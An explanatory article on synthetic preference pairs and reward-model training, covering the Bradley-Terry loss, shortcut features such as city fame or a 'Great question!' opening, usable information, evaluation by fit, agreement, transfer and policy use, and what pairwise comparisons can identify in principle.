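# Can a reward model learn the quality difference in synthetic preference pairs?

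## What is a synthetic preference pair, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, collect these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They then use the scores to train the chatbot. In the original form of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people decided which response was better. In a synthetic preference pair, the label comes instead from another AI system, a scoring function, or how somebody made the two responses.

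For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a synthetic preference pair could have "The capital of Australia is Canberra." as the chosen response and the same sentence with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" as the rejected response. Nobody has to judge this pair, because whoever swapped the city already knows which response is wrong. The pair is meant to convey a difference in factual correctness, but it is harder to determine whether a reward model trained on thousands of such pairs will score answers by their correctness.

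### Why preferences, and why synthetic ones

A program can check the answer to a sum, but nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply. Comparing responses avoids the need for one. In the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the intuition that people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For example, someone who can't write a decent poem can still choose between two. However, "chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair. If two models were asked for the capital of Australia and one answered Sydney and the other Vienna, an annotator could reasonably mark Sydney as the better response because it is at least in Australia.

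Human labels are also an imperfect measure of truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators judge under time pressure and within a culture, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Human preference labels are expensive, too. Lambert estimates that one costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. He says a fairly small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and much of the early data is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. By 2024, some developers had already switched to mostly synthetic data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a chatbot whose developers used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them preference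 data, and generated over 98% of their fine-tuning data synthetically.

Human labels are still in use. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls the picture for preference data mixed. He says academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel over many pairs, but if an AI labeller makes the same mistake every time, a reward model can learn it as though it were the preference.

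### Four sources of synthetic pairs

The simplest way to make a synthetic preference pair is to have a language model, instead of a person, compare two existing responses. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model reads a prompt, two responses and some written principles, then picks the response that is better and fits the principles more closely. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used an AI judge on about 155,000 pairs from the chatbot comparison site Arena that people had already voted on. The judge agreed with the human vote 68% of the time. We can't tell from this figure how often the judge was wrong, because some of the human votes must have been wrong too.

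A developer can instead write or edit a response to make it deliberately better or worse, as in the Canberra pair. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on a dataset whose makers planted bugs in working programs, removed comments that would have revealed the bugs, and paired the broken versions with the corrected ones. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a method for instructions that a program can check. A model answers the same question twice, once with a constraint such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, and the response that obeys the constraint becomes the chosen one.

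Preference pairs can also come from a large pool of samples. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples 64 responses to each prompt from a language model, ranks them with a preference model trained beforehand, and keeps the best and worst as a pair. Two responses from opposite ends of a ranking are more likely to be in the right order than two picked at random. However, the new reward model inherits the preference model's biases. If the preference model favors confident prose, the top-ranked answer to a question about Australia's capital may be a confident paragraph that wrongly names Sydney.

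Finally, researchers who want to measure exactly what a model learns can compute the labels from a reward they already know. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), which studies agents that choose actions rather than write text, does this with a hidden reward function. The function scores each action, and a random draw that favours the better action produces the label. The agent sees the labels but not the scores. Experiments with language models often treat the scores of a large reward model, called a gold reward model, as the true reward. Such labels can be ideal for an experiment even if they don't match human preferences, because the experimenters know the reward that produced them.

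### From comparisons to scores

Whatever the source of the label, the usual training method is the same. It rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from it. Give every response a strength, which is some positive number $p$. The probability that the chosen response $c$ beats the rejected response $r$ is its share of the combined strength:

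$$P(c \text{ beats } r) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

A neural network produces numbers that may be negative, so write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{s}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_c}$ then leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the two scores:

$$P(c \text{ beats } r) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}} = \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

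The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probabilities of separate labels multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair therefore contributes a loss of

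$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_c - s_r)}\right)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences. It adds that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single number. People use the model because it yields a simple loss.

Suppose a reward model early in training gives the Canberra answer a score of 1.1 and the Sydney answer 0.9. The difference of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.55 that Canberra wins and a loss of about 0.60. If the difference were 2, the probability would be about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. The table gives these values and two others. Its last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The slope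 equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong order.

| Canberra score minus Sydney score | Probability that Canberra wins | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If training could move the two scores directly, one step of size 1 from the difference of 0.2 would raise the Canberra score by 0.45 to 1.55 and lower the Sydney score by the same amount to 0.45. The new difference would be 1.10, the probability would be 0.75 and the loss would fall to 0.29. The next step would be smaller, because less of the error remains. A wrong label pushes harder the further ahead the model already puts the correct answer, as the first row of the table shows. If the model puts Canberra ahead by 2 and is then trained on a mislabelled pair with Sydney as the chosen response, the loss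 is 2.13 and the push towards Sydney is 0.88, seven times the push that a correct label would exert.

In real training, each step changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights. A reward model is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Every response passes through the same weights, so a step on the Canberra pair also shifts the scores of answers about Turkey and poems about goldfish. A reward model needs these shared weights to score responses that were absent from its training data, but they also let it pick up habits that nobody intended. Lambert notes that developers typically go through the data only once to keep the model from overfitting to the training pairs.

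The finished reward model then helps train a policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, as Pace and colleagues describe.

### What the label leaves out

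The label on the Canberra pair shows which answer is preferred but not why, and several rules would produce the same order. A reward model might score true statements above false ones, or it might favour the word "Canberra", the longer city name, or the city that fewer tourists have heard of. If each rule scores the Canberra answer higher by 2, each has a loss of 0.13, so training on this pair alone does not favour the rule about truth over the others.

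Only other pairs can distinguish between these rules. If the prompt asks which city has the famous opera house, and Sydney is chosen over Canberra, every rule except correctness fails. But a developer could build a whole dataset by replacing capitals with better-known cities, such as Ankara with Istanbul, Wellington with Auckland, and Ottawa with Toronto. The rule about word length would fail because Istanbul is longer than Ankara, but the rule that the less famous city wins would fit every pair. A feature like this, which predicts the label without being the quality the label stands for, is a shortcut. Even carefully constructed pairs can contain one. In Lambert's book, the goldfish poem written without the constraint also turned out to be the weaker poem, so that pair differs in both obedience and literary merit.

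The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. A copy of the Canberra sentence with a spelling mistake would be labeled as rejected, just like the copy that names Sydney, though naming the wrong city is a far worse error. Human annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually discard this information. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary label for training. Meta made an exception for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. A pair rated 5 and 2, for example, could have a margin of 3, so its scores would need to be much further apart to reach the same loss as without the margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

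So the reward model has to infer both the reason for a preference and its size from patterns across many pairs, and combine them in one score with everything else that led a person or model to prefer a response, from honesty to formatting. It may fail to do this. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared two small reward models on human-labelled pairs from Anthropic. A fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored the chosen response higher in 62% of the test pairs, and a simple linear model did so in 66%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

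Some of that shortfall comes from the labels. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on such human test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree. Lambert and colleagues therefore assembled test pairs that people had verified, many with a definite flaw in the rejected response, such as a bug or a wrong fact. On the section with trick questions and subtly different instructions, the best of their top 20 models scored 76.8%, and several others did no better than chance. NVIDIA reported 87.1% on that section later the same year, so some reward models could do the task. But the models that scored at chance had also trained on preference data, and annotator disagreement doesn't explain their scores on these verified pairs.

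Differences between the labelled preference and the learned one show up on prompts that were not in the training data. A reward model trained on the Canberra pair, and on all the others with a famous city as the wrong answer, may well score Bern above Zurich. It could do so equally well by preferring correct answers or by using the shortcut of preferring the less famous city. Comparing Paris with Lyon as the capital of France would distinguish these explanations, because the shortcut would favour Lyon.

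## What does it mean for a pair to be meaningful to a learned reward?

The Canberra pair has a clear difference, and anyone can check its label in an atlas. Whether the pair is meaningful to a reward model depends on how we define "meaningful."

A pair could be called meaningful if its label is correct, as it is for the Canberra pair. But a correctly labeled pair might teach the reward model nothing about capitals if both sentences were in a language it had never processed. A pair could also be called meaningful if people would choose the response labeled as better. Most people who know the capital would choose Canberra, but some people believe it is Sydney, and their votes would make the pair look doubtful even though its label is correct.

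"Meaningful" could also mean that the reward model can predict the label. A model that favours less famous cities predicts the label, but for the wrong reason. Or it could mean that training on the pair improves something else, such as the ranking of other true and false answers, or a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores. A pair with a correct and predictable label may do little to improve either. If the reward model already scores Canberra far higher, training on the pair hardly changes the weights.

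### Four tests of recovery

Recovery is how well a reward model ranks responses by the quality the pairs were meant to encode. Researchers measure it with at least four tests, and the same pairs can score well on one and badly on another.

The easiest test to run is *fit*. The researcher holds back some of the pairs, trains a reward model on the rest, and measures how often it scores the chosen response higher in the held-back pairs. High accuracy shows that the model learned something in the responses that predicts the label, but this could be a shortcut. On the dataset that pairs capitals with better-known cities, a model that always scores the less famous city higher will reach 100% accuracy, because the held-back pairs contain the same shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns of a similar problem when the rejected responses are all obviously bad, since the pairs may teach a model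 about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness. Low accuracy is ambiguous too. The labels may be noisy, the responses may be nearly equivalent, or the model may be too small or have had too few examples.

*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) illustrates the limits of judging a reward model by how well it fits preference pairs. The paper trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset scored by GPT-4, and on several sets of logic problems. Roughly speaking, each model was accurate on held-back pairs from its own training data. However, the models' scores on the reasoning section of RewardBench, the verified test pairs that Lambert and colleagues assembled, didn't match their performance in the paper's other experiments.

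*Agreement* can be measured without training on the pairs. An existing reward model scores both responses, and the researcher counts how often its ranking matches the label. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public datasets with the reward model FsfairX. Its ranking matched the label in only 70–80% of pairs in four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and the human-scored HelpSteer. It matched more often in the fifth, a set of programs with planted bugs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot.

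When FsfairX and a label disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. Some disputed pairs may be near ties, since UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score and the choice between them is then arbitrary. High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can share a bias. FsfairX had trained on UltraFeedback, so it wasn't an independent check on that dataset. In some of the program pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. For the Canberra pair, agreement would show that a model which already knows the capital can recognise the difference, but not that another model could learn it from the pair.

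To test *transfer*, the researcher trains a reward model on the pairs and scores it on pairs made another way, with labels from people or from a factual check. Paris against Lyon is a transfer test for the famous-city dataset. A shortcut is unlikely to produce a high score unless it also works on the test pairs, as it may if the better answers in both sets are longer. A low score could mean that the model learned a shortcut or that the test is about something else. For example, a reward model that recognises capitals perfectly may still judge poems badly.

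*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared four preference datasets by training a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each, using the same frozen language model, and testing all four versions on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Another reward model labelled the test pairs, so the experiment measured transfer to that model's ranking, not to human judgement. One of the four training sets was also UltraFeedback, so its result is closer to a test of fit than of transfer.

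The last test, *use*, is to train a policy on the reward and see whether its responses improve by some other measure. This test is closest to what developers want. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gave nine reward models the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and had each model pick the chosen and rejected responses. It then trained a copy of the same chatbot on each set of picks and compared the copies' scores on Arena. Two reward models from the same developer, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, led to scores of 1176 and 1173, a difference well within the margin of error.

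A good result on the other tests doesn't guarantee a good policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained two policies from the same starting model, each with a different reward model. The two reward models had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed.

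A good policy also doesn't show that the reward model recovered much. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or had trained on different prompts, so a bad policy can result from a mismatch even if the pairs were fine. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason why accuracy is only loosely connected to policy performance. Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but some errors are harmless to policy training and some even help. For example, it probably matters little if a reward model misorders two answers that the policy would almost never write. The paper's version of accuracy, which weights errors by the harm they do, usually tracked policy performance better, but the correlation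 could still be weak.

### Usable information

Accuracy records only whether the model ranked a pair correctly. Usable information measures how much a particular kind of model can get from the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) motivates it with the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. Shannon's information theory assumes unlimited computing power, so by its measure the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even if the person reading them lacks the computing power to decrypt them and can't use any of it.

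The definition therefore starts with a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all the reward models that developers could get by fine-tuning one particular language model. Let $X$ be the prompt with its two responses and $Y$ the label. Find the model in the family that predicts the labels best when it sees $X$, and the one that predicts them best when it sees a blank input, $\varnothing$. The usable information is the average improvement:

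$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The result is in bits and is never negative, because a model in the family can always ignore its input. It is zero if the label is independent of the responses.

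Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended this to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model, $g$, on blank inputs and another, $g'$, on the real ones. For an example $x$ with label $y$ that neither copy has trained on, the pointwise information is

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

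We can shuffle the responses in each preference pair so that the chosen one comes first half the time. A model that isn't given the pair can then do no better than assign each position a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. If the model that is given the pair assigns the chosen response a probability of $p$, the pair reduces the loss by $1 + \log_2 p$ bits.

| Probability on the labelled response | Score difference in the Bradley-Terry model | Pointwise information in bits |
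|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.74 |

The second row shows the reward model early in training, when it put Canberra ahead by 0.2. It ranks the pair correctly but gets only 0.14 bits from it. The measure is closely related to the training loss. Dividing the loss of 0.60 by $\ln 2$ converts it to 0.86 bits, and subtracting that from 1 gives the 0.14.

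Usable information takes a model's confidence into account, so it can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten rounds on a dataset of sentence pairs. By the last round, usable information on the test set had fallen to its lowest value, while accuracy had declined only slightly.

A negative value, as in the last row, means that the model would have done better to guess. Mislabelling can cause this. Among the ten lowest-valued sentences in a grammar dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found several that they considered mislabelled, such as "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical. But a correct pair can have a negative value too, if the model has learned a shortcut. Suppose the famous-city dataset also contains one pair with Paris chosen over Lyon. A model that has learned to favour less famous cities might give Paris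 a probability of 0.30, and the pair's value would then be −0.74 bits. Deleting the pair as a labelling error would remove the only evidence against the shortcut.

The same pair can also give one model a lot of information and another none. A large language model that learned Australia's capital from its original training text might give the Canberra answer a probability of 0.95, and so get 0.93 bits. A small model that never learned the capital can't tell which city is right, so it gives the Canberra answer 0.50 and gets 0 bits. If a program first looked up the capital and added it to the prompt, the pair could become usable for the small model too, much as decrypting a message makes it usable.

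If one family of models contains another, the best model in the larger family can in theory extract at least as much information as the best model in the smaller one, but training on limited data may not find the best model. Xu and colleagues show that estimates of usable information become less certain as the family grows more complex. The form of the predictor also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a model's internal representation can contain information that a linear predictor can't extract. A reward model made of a frozen language model and a linear scoring layer could therefore miss a difference that the language model does represent.

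However, usable information includes anything that helps predict the label, even if it isn't the intended quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 0.724 bits of it in a hate speech dataset for BERT, a language model from 2018. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. So most of the information BERT could use was in those words, which are a poor guide to whether someone is insulting a person or quoting an insult.

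Researchers can use the same technique to look for a suspected shortcut in preference pairs. For example, they could delete everything but the city names and measure how much information is left. But when the shortcut and the quality always occur together, as they do in the famous-city dataset, no measurement on the pairs alone can show which of the two a reward model uses. Once you know which city is less famous, knowing which answer is correct adds zero bits, and vice versa.

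### Changing only the intended quality

To find out, we have to change one thing at a time. By the causal criterion, a reward model has learned the intended quality if its score changes when only that quality changes and stays about the same when only something else does. For example, correcting the capital should raise the score, while changing the font should leave it about the same.

Some developers use a similar idea to make pairs. *Anyprefer* (2025), a system for generating preference data, has a language model rate each pair and instructs it that the rejected response should be worse in some way but not differ in too many ways. If the preferred response is that the capital of France is Paris, then "The capital of France is London" is a good rejected response. "France is a country in Europe" is a bad one because it changes the topic, and "Capital France London is" is also bad because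 it gets both the city and the grammar wrong.

Even a careful swap of "Sydney" for "Canberra" changes more than whether the answer is correct, because Sydney is also a shorter name and a more famous city. One way to control for this is to keep the same two one-word answers and change the question from which city is Australia's capital to which city has the famous opera house. This reverses which answer is correct without changing the length of the names or the fame of the cities.

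The table shows what three imaginary reward models would do. Each model follows a single rule and scores its preferred answer 2 points higher than the other.

| Rule | Capital of Australia: Canberra minus Sydney | City with the opera house: Canberra minus Sydney | Capital of France: Paris minus Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the correct answer | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Prefer the less famous city | +2 | +2 | −2 |
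| Prefer the longer name | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The opera house question reveals both wrong rules, but the question about France doesn't reveal the rule about length, because Paris is also a longer name than Lyon. The table gives score differences because individual scores can't be compared between questions.

This check works well for facts. It is much harder to apply to qualities such as clarity, because an editor who makes an explanation clearer will often change its length too, and there may be no second question that the muddled version answers better. A model can also pass the check for capitals and fail it for medicine, so the result only covers the kinds of change tested.

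### When users want different things

Neither Canberra nor Sydney is a wrong answer to "Which Australian city should I visit for a weekend?" According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), however, standard reward modelling assumes that people share the same preferences and merges annotators' choices into one label by majority vote or a similar method.

Suppose seven out of ten users would prefer the Sydney answer, and each label comes from one user picked at random. A reward model does best by giving Sydney a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. Averaged over users, the pair is worth only 0.12 bits. A model that gave Sydney 0.95 would be right equally often, but it would average −0.35 bits because it would give the other three users' choice a probability of only 0.05. If an AI labeller instead picks Sydney every time, the labels no longer show that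 users disagree, and the overconfident model appears to get 0.93 bits from the pair.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a pair is subjective, since people also disagree about factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how judges compare responses on individual attributes from how they weigh those attributes. They had 21 language models choose between the responses in about 50,000 pairs and compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair of home workout plans, for example, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which plan was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on a small set of selected cases. When judges agree on the attributes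 but not on the winner, the label mostly records how the judge weighs the attributes. But when the models chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, so some of their disagreements were about facts that one could check.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model handles subjective pairs. They had three annotators read 150 pairs from six datasets, decide whether each prompt had one correct answer or several, and estimate how many of ten people would prefer each response. The correlation between the average estimate and the predictions of a popular open reward model was 0.802 for the 44 pairs whose prompts had one correct answer and 0.572 for the 106 pairs whose prompts had several.

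Correlations tend to be lower when the true values are close together, as they may be if opinion is divided on most of the subjective pairs. But the average error was also larger for these pairs, 0.26 compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reward model seems to have been worse at them. The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that the correlation was also weak for pairs of paraphrases, since it was 0.631 for paraphrases and 0.640 for other pairs. All these figures depend on three people's guesses about what ten others would prefer.

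As a remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin, similar to the one Meta used for Llama 2. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.8 and a 5–5 split gives 0, so the training loss requires a larger score difference where the votes agree. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed for the others. With so few test pairs, the gain could be due to chance. Ten samples from one model also may not vary the way ten people would. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can capture the diversity of human preferences is mixed.

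## What can training on pairs recover in principle?

If a developer had unlimited preference pairs and could always find the scores that fit them best, any mistake the reward model still made would come from the pairs themselves or from the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, works out what the reward model would learn in this case. Most analyses of the Bradley-Terry model assume that every response has a true score and examine how well training recovers it. Pukdee and colleagues start from the pairs instead, because pairs made by an AI labeller or a script that plants errors may not follow any score.

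Let $P(x, a, b)$ be the probability that a pair drawn from the dataset has the prompt $x$, the chosen response $a$ and the rejected response $b$. The same two responses may also turn up with the opposite label, with probability $P(x, b, a)$. The conditional preference distribution is the share of their meetings that $a$ wins:

$$\omega(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{P(x, a, b)}{P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a)}$$

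If Canberra is the chosen answer in 80 of every 100 pairs that compare it with Sydney, the value is 0.8. The value is the same whether the other 20 pairs come from careless annotators, a faulty script or people who believe Sydney is the capital. A reward model has to reproduce this distribution.

### When one score per response is enough

A Bradley-Terry score can reproduce the distribution only if the odds combine in a particular way. The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $P(x, a, b)$ divided by $P(x, b, a)$. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal $e^{s_a - s_b}$, or $e^{s_a}$ divided by $e^{s_b}$. So there must be a positive number $h$ for each response such that

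$$\frac{P(x, a, b)}{P(x, b, a)} = \frac{h(x, a)}{h(x, b)}$$

With three responses, the odds for two pairs then fix the odds for the third. If Canberra beats Sydney 2 to 1 and Sydney beats Vienna 3 to 1, Canberra must beat Vienna 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If Canberra beats Vienna 99% of the time instead, no set of three scores can match all three probabilities exactly.

Preferences can also be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. A judge might prefer answer A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C is friendlier. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

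Training still produces a score in these cases, and Pukdee and colleagues show which one. The average Bradley-Terry loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = C + Z \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(a \succ b \mid x) \,\|\, \sigma(s_a - s_b)\big) \right]$$

The constants $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the score. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probability is from the real one and is zero only when the two match. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. So if some Bradley-Terry score matches the preferences and the network can represent it, the best possible training recovers the preference probabilities for the pairs in the data. Otherwise it finds the available score with the smallest average divergence.

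The weights matter when the fit isn't exact. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and that judges compare all three pairs equally often. The best score gives all three answers the same value, so it predicts 50% for every pair. The reward model would appear to have learned nothing, even though every pair has a clear favourite. Now suppose the judges have the same preferences but almost never compare C with A. The best score then puts A ahead of B by 0.85 and B ahead of C by 0.85, so it predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the judges prefer A only 30% of the time.

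### Learning the difference between two generators

Constructed pairs often come from two sources. For example, a developer might take the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. Suppose that a "good" generator writes the response $a$ with probability $p_{\text{good}}(a \mid x)$, that a "bad" one writes $b$ with probability $p_{\text{bad}}(b \mid x)$, and that neither response depends on the other once the prompt is fixed. The probability of the labelled pair is then a product:

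$$P(x, a, b) = P(x)\; p_{\text{good}}(a \mid x)\; p_{\text{bad}}(b \mid x)$$

To get the same two responses with the opposite label, the good generator must write $b$ and the bad one $a$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $P(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(x, a, b)}{P(x, b, a)} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(a \mid x) \,/\, p_{\text{bad}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{good}}(b \mid x) \,/\, p_{\text{bad}}(b \mid x)}$$

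This is one number for $a$ divided by one number for $b$, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. The logarithm of that number is the score, so for any response $y$

$$s(x, y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{good}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response's score is positive if the good generator is more likely to write it, negative if the bad generator is, and zero if both are equally likely to. The score therefore measures the evidence about which generator wrote the response. Quality affects the score only by changing how likely each generator is to write the response, and any other difference between the generators' writing habits affects it in the same way.

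Suppose the good generator answers correctly 70% of the time and opens with "Great question!" 90% of the time. The bad generator answers correctly 50% of the time and opens that way 10% of the time. The two features are independent within each generator, so the probability of a correct answer with the opening is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the good generator and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the bad one.

| Response | Good generator | Bad generator | Ideal score |
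|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the opening | 0.63 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| Wrong, with the opening | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| Correct, without the opening | 0.07 | 0.45 | −1.86 |
| Wrong, without the opening | 0.03 | 0.45 | −2.71 |

The ideal score puts a wrong answer that starts with "Great question!" 3.55 points above a correct answer that doesn't, which gives the wrong answer a 97% chance of being chosen. This is the correct prediction of the label, because in such a pair there is a 97% chance that the good generator wrote the answer with the opening.

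The held-out accuracy of this score is about 92%. In 81% of pairs, only the chosen response has the opening, and the score ranks all of these pairs correctly. In 1%, only the rejected response has it, and the score ranks them all wrongly. In the other 18%, both responses have the opening or neither does, so the ranking depends on which answers are correct. Half of these pairs are ties, because both answers are right or both are wrong. If a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy on this 18% is 60%, and the total is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.60 ≈ 0.92.

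On held-out pairs, a score based only on correctness would reach 60% accuracy, and one based only on the opening would reach 90%. Someone who picked a reward model by held-out accuracy would choose one that detects "Great question!" over one that judges correctness perfectly. The problem would show up on test pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of having the opening, the ideal score ranks only 75% of these pairs correctly. If all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones have it, the ideal score ranks none of the pairs correctly.

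This is already the best score for these pairs, so more data from the same generators wouldn't help. The developer has to change the generators. If both use the opening 90% of the time, the opening contributes $\log(0.9/0.9) = 0$ to the score, which then depends only on correctness. The best possible held-out accuracy drops from 92% to 60%, even though the reward model now ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

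We can also run the formula backwards. To teach a target score $r^*$, Pukdee and colleagues choose generators for which

$$p_{\text{good}}(y \mid x) = e^{r^*(x, y)}\; p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose correct answers should score 2 points more than wrong ones, and the bad generator is correct half the time. The good generator's odds of being correct must be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the bad generator's, which makes it correct 88% of the time. The two generators' correct answers must also look the same, as must their wrong answers. A developer could meet these conditions by sampling from a single model and sorting the responses into two sets that differ only in how often they are correct. However, this requires a reliable way to check correctness, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the target score is what the developer wants to learn.

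### What the comparisons leave open

Even unlimited pairs don't determine the scores completely. If each pair compares two answers to the same prompt, only the difference between their scores matters, so we can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without affecting any comparison. If a model gives the Canberra answer to one prompt a score of 2 and the Paris answer to another a score of 102, we can't conclude that the Paris answer is better.

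*ResponseRank* (2025) concludes more generally that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. Pairs of answers to different prompts would provide such a connection. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

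Whether pairs reveal the size of a difference depends on the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the true scores of Canberra, Sydney and Vienna are 3, 1 and 0. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks Canberra over Sydney 88% of the time and Sydney over Vienna 73% of the time. If Sydney's true score is 2.5 instead, these figures become 62% and 92%. With enough labels for each pair, we could tell the two cases apart, but a labeller who never makes a mistake would give identical labels in both.

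In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove results of this kind for agents that act over many steps. Their labellers compare sequences of actions by total reward. When mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, infinitely many comparisons reveal the sizes of the differences in reward. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order, so multiplying every reward by 2 changes no label. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result about sizes relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Comparisons from a labeller who makes mistakes 10% of the time, however close the two answers are, wouldn't reveal the sizes either.

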